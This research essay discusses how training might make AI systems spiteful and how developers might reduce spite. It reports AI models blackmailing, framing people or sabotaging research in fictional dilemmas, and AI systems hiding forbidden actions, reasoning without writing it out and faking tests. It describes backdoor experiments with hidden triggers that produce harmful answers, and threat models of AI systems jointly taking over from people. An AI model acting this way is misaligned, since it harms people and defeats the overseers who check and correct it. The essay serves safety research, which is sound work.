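If A wants everyone else to lose, it counts people's loss of 50 as a gain of 25 for itself. Removing this general spite makes war less likely and a joint takeover less attractive, but removing spite that A feels only towards B makes a joint takeover more attractive. Developers should therefore prioritize removing general spite, and should not assume that ending a feud between two AI systems will help people.

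Macé and colleagues also warn that rivals might offer worse deals to an aligned system once they know it is less spiteful. They expect this effect to be small, since rivals may not know how developers trained the system or may already have made their own commitments. They think work to reduce spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm.

### How training could reward spite

Developers may be able to predict that a training method favours spite even if they can't predict what else a system will come to want. In an example from 2022, two AI systems report to human overseers on the state of a vault. The overseers repeatedly select whichever system earns the higher reward, so each system gains by reducing the other's reward and may come to want to harm its rival's interests as an end in itself. This can happen whether the systems have learned to value the truth, their overseers' approval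 or something else, because harming the rival helps in every case.

Judging each system by its own score removes the incentive for spite, even if it does nothing to make the reports honest. Suppose two systems each score 10 if they leave each other alone, and sabotage lowers the saboteur's score by 1 and the victim's by 3. Overseers who select the higher scorer will then select the saboteur, by 9 to 7, while overseers who compare each score with a fixed standard will mark the saboteur down for losing a point.

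The argument applies only before a system works out that it is in training and starts behaving well for that reason. After that, its behaviour may no longer reveal or shape what it wants. Spite is most dangerous when it extends to any opponent, not just the one from training. Training in several competitive settings may make this more likely, because a single rule of finding out what the other side wants and frustrating it is simpler than a separate grudge against each opponent.

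Macé and colleagues describe other ways that spite could arise. A system known to be spiteful may get its way in games like Chicken, because others expect it to accept heavy losses. A system that imitates people may copy their habit of retaliating even when they gain nothing. Training can also fail to correct vengefulness. If several systems cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever, and none ever betrays the others, the punishment never happens, so nothing in training reveals that it is too harsh.

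Developers already use rewards that could have this effect. In *SPIRAL* (2025), a language model learns to reason by playing games against itself, and one side's reward is the negative of the other's. A player that wants to win and a player that wants its opponent to lose make the same moves, so both motives earn the same reward. *SPIRAL* is about reasoning and does not show that the model became spiteful. Forethought suggests testing for this effect directly by comparing models trained only on games of this kind with models also trained on games where both sides can gain.

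Macé and colleagues recommend replacing such games, where possible, with tasks that teach the same abilities. They would also reward agents for benefiting others, and tell the people who provide demonstrations how to behave in disputes. Some of this would take little effort. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* considers a similar problem in research tournaments, where a prize for the top entry can give entrants a reason to lower everyone else's score.

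### Signs of spite in current models

*neuralFOMO* (2025) tests language models for preferences that resemble envy. In one of its games, Qwen-3-30B began by cooperating, but after its opponent made an aggressive move, it gave up four points to lower the opponent's score. *neuralFOMO* calls this spite, but the move could also have been an attempt to deter further aggression. Deterrence would be a poor explanation if Qwen did the same when it had been told that no more moves would follow.

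*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* has a category for lies that lower both the liar's payoff and the group's. Simple self-interest can't explain these lies, but a model could still tell one by mistake. Researchers would need to check that the model understood the payoffs before treating the lie as spite.

In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into separate features, to amplify features linked to narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism in Llama-3.3-70B. The model became much more exploitative, aggressive and callous in unfamiliar scenarios, but could still recognise what others felt. If malice can be separated from understanding in this way, developers may be able to weaken it without making a model worse at dealing with people. The experiment also shows that someone with access to a model's internals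 can strengthen malice.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A case for model persona research* describes the center's current experiments on how malicious personas arise in language models and how to prevent them. The center expects this work to reduce both existential risk and s-risk. There is no agreed way to measure spite yet. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* invites proposals to define and measure traits such as spite and vengefulness, find their causes, and test whether they persist through further training. It also warns against producing systems that always cooperate, since others would exploit them and few people would deploy them.

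### Influencing a system that stays misaligned

If developers could remove spite from a misaligned system, it seems that they should also be able to align it completely. Stastny (2025), in *Plan B*, a talk on experiments he did for the Center on Long-Term Risk, gave several reasons why they might manage only the first:

- A system that behaves well just to get through training doesn't need to settle every detail of what it wants afterwards, so training might still influence the details.
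- The part of the system that pretends to be aligned probably shares some machinery with the part that is misaligned, and training that changes this machinery affects both.
- Lying is risky when researchers are looking for lies. A system might hide only some of its goals, which would leave the others exposed to training.

Stastny tested the idea on models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) had trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training could leave such a backdoor in place.

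In an early trial, Stastny trained GPT-3.5 to answer "MEOW MEOW MEOW" when given a trigger. He then trained it to write in lower case, using examples without the trigger. In one version, the trigger still worked every time, but about half of the miaows were now in lower case, so the second round of training had changed a hidden behaviour without triggering it. In other versions, the trigger stopped working and the model wrote everything in lower case.

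The main experiment trained Llama-3 8B, Mistral Small and Qwen 2.5 32B in two stages of 3,000 to 5,000 examples each. In the first stage, the models learned to give useful answers to harmful requests, such as how to make a bomb, when the trigger was present and to refuse otherwise. In the second stage, which never included the trigger, they learned to prefer refusals to answers, and useless answers to useful ones. Stastny included harmless requests with helpful answers so that the models would not become useless at everything.

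After the first stage, an AI judge rated the triggered answers at about 7.5 out of 10 for how useful they were for causing harm. Safety training that taught only refusal barely changed this score. Plan B greatly reduced the number of highly harmful answers, though some remained. The models still answered most triggered requests, but their answers were mostly useless. Plan B also worked to some extent against jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training). The models' scores on two general benchmarks hardly fell.

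Surprising training data can destroy a backdoor by accident, so the researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested a control that replaced the useless answers with refusals in German. This control removed much of the backdoor when Stastny used one stock sentence for every refusal. With more natural refusals, it worked better than ordinary safety training but not as well as Plan B.

Plan B sometimes rewarded a useless answer, which had the side effect of making the models refuse harmful requests less often in general, although they almost never gave useful help. Stastny advised AI companies to test the method thoroughly before using it. He had not compared it with standard techniques for removing backdoors, and he expected repeating both training stages many times to make a model resistant.

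None of these experiments involved spite, although Stastny named spiteful goals among the things such work might prevent and suggested testing this later. The first stage trained the models to answer when triggered, and Plan B changed the quality of the answers but mostly not the tendency to give them. Stastny suspected that Plan B worked because the models did not care much about quality. Spite might be harder to change in a system that had won its training games by being spiteful.

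Macé and colleagues consider two ways that training might form a system's goals. Early habits might become a final goal, in which case developers need to predict which habits a training method produces and what goals those habits turn into. Or the order of training might hardly matter, and the system might end up with whatever goal fits its rewards most naturally. In that case, less competitive rewards would reduce spite, unless training favours systems that pretend to share the intended goal. Macé and colleagues are not confident that developers can reduce spite in misaligned systems, but think current knowledge does not rule it out.

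### How far such training carries over

Developers can't rehearse a struggle between AI systems that have escaped control, so any training against spite has to work in situations unlike the ones it covered. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this problem with older Claude models, using fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, frame someone for a crime or sabotage research.

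Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of these tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations only reduced the rate to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 per cent. Training it on conversations in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked just as well with one twenty-eighth as much data, and gave the best overall result on a separate audit of the model's behaviour.

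Rewarding A for peaceful moves in a bargaining game might therefore make it peaceful only in similar games. Teaching it why it is wrong to harm others just to harm them might have a broader effect. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on near copies of a test makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. A test for spite could fail in the same way if A were trained on near copies of it. They also found that the gains from their better methods lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

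Lindsey (2026), who studies the internals of models at Anthropic, gives reasons for caution in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The update reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. It also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers who look for spite by reading what a model writes to itself may therefore miss more of it.

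In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found that even training against specific failures could have wider effects. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits lasting several turns, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But these problems already had public benchmarks that the agents could use to improve their methods, while spite has no agreed measure yet.

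These findings are compatible. Training can carry over, but developers can't assume it will, and success on the original test is weak evidence that it has. Kutasov and colleagues attributed the failures they studied to gaps in safety training. A system that wants to keep its own goals and knows people are trying to change them would be a harder case.

Forethought raises the related concern that fine-tuning may fix only the cases developers can test. It suggests, as a last resort, training several models under different conditions and deploying the one that appears least spiteful. Models without spite might be common enough to find this way, whereas models with something as complex as human values would not be. The plan could still fail if the models recognised the test and faked their answers.

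### Weighing the measures

The effects of a measure on people can be combined in a simple formula:

Net benefit = (fall in chance of war × harm to people) + (fall in chance of extreme suffering × its weight) − (rise in chance of joint takeover × its loss)

In the opening example, people held 50, war destroyed 30 of it, and a hostile pact took everything. If the harm from a joint takeover is set at 100, the harm from war is 60. These numbers, like the others in this calculation, are illustrative. A measure that makes war 10 percentage points less likely is then worth 6 to people, and a 6-point rise in the chance of a joint takeover would cancel that benefit. If the measure also makes an outcome with a harm of 1,000 half a point less likely, it is worth another 5, and it would take an 11-point rise in the chance of a joint takeover to cancel the total benefit.

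The break-even point also depends on how much harm the war would do:

| Harm to people from war | Break-even rise in joint takeover | The same, with the half-point fall in extreme suffering |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (a skirmish) | 1 point | 6 points |
| 60 | 6 points | 11 points |
| 90 (people lose almost everything) | 9 points | 14 points |

For a skirmish, nearly all the benefit comes from the fall in extreme suffering. Someone who gives extreme suffering a weight of 100 instead of 1,000 would accept only a 1.5-point rise in joint takeover in this case.

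The limit of 6 points matches the earlier finding that people should want peace if it has more than a 0.4 chance of sparing them. If 10 wars in every 100 cases became peace, and 6 of those 10 agreements turned against people, the chance of a joint takeover would rise by 6 points. But better promises would also affect systems that would never have fought. If A and B would otherwise have remained wary rivals in 70 of every 100 cases, and better promises turned a tenth of those rivalries into pacts against people, the chance of a joint takeover would rise by 7 points, which is more than enough to cancel the benefit of preventing the 10 wars.

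The terms also change from one stage to the next. While people are in control, there may be little risk of war to remove, and a 1-point fall in that risk justifies only a 0.6-point rise in the risk of joint takeover. After people lose control, a joint takeover can do them little further harm, so almost any measure that reduces war or suffering is worth taking. The hardest choices come while control is contested, when all three terms can be large. If a contract service that people run becomes dangerous at that stage, they can withdraw it, but they may be unable to reverse a change in A's and B's goals.

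Reducing general spite does well under this formula because it makes war and deliberate cruelty less likely and weakens one motive for a takeover. Surrogate goals add little takeover risk, but their benefit depends on whether threateners believe the AI really has those goals. Methods that let AI systems make binding commitments to each other without human involvement carry the greatest risk of joint takeover, and are hardest to justify while people still have some control.

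Training against spite might change only one misaligned system in five. That would shrink its benefits and its effect on alliances together, making the training less valuable but not harmful. But even training that doesn't reduce spite can do harm by creating false confidence. If a system learns to pass a test for spite without becoming less spiteful, people may give it more power than they otherwise would.

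Nobody has measured how likely powerful misaligned systems are to fight, or how much any of these measures would change that likelihood or the chance of a joint takeover. The half-point fall in extreme suffering is a guess about something that has never happened. Experiments could suggest the direction of the effects. Researchers could train some models only on games with a winner and a loser and others on a mixture of games, then compare how often each group rejects a fair division and how often it informs on a partner who proposes to cheat people. The weight of 1,000 is a moral judgement that no experiment could settle.
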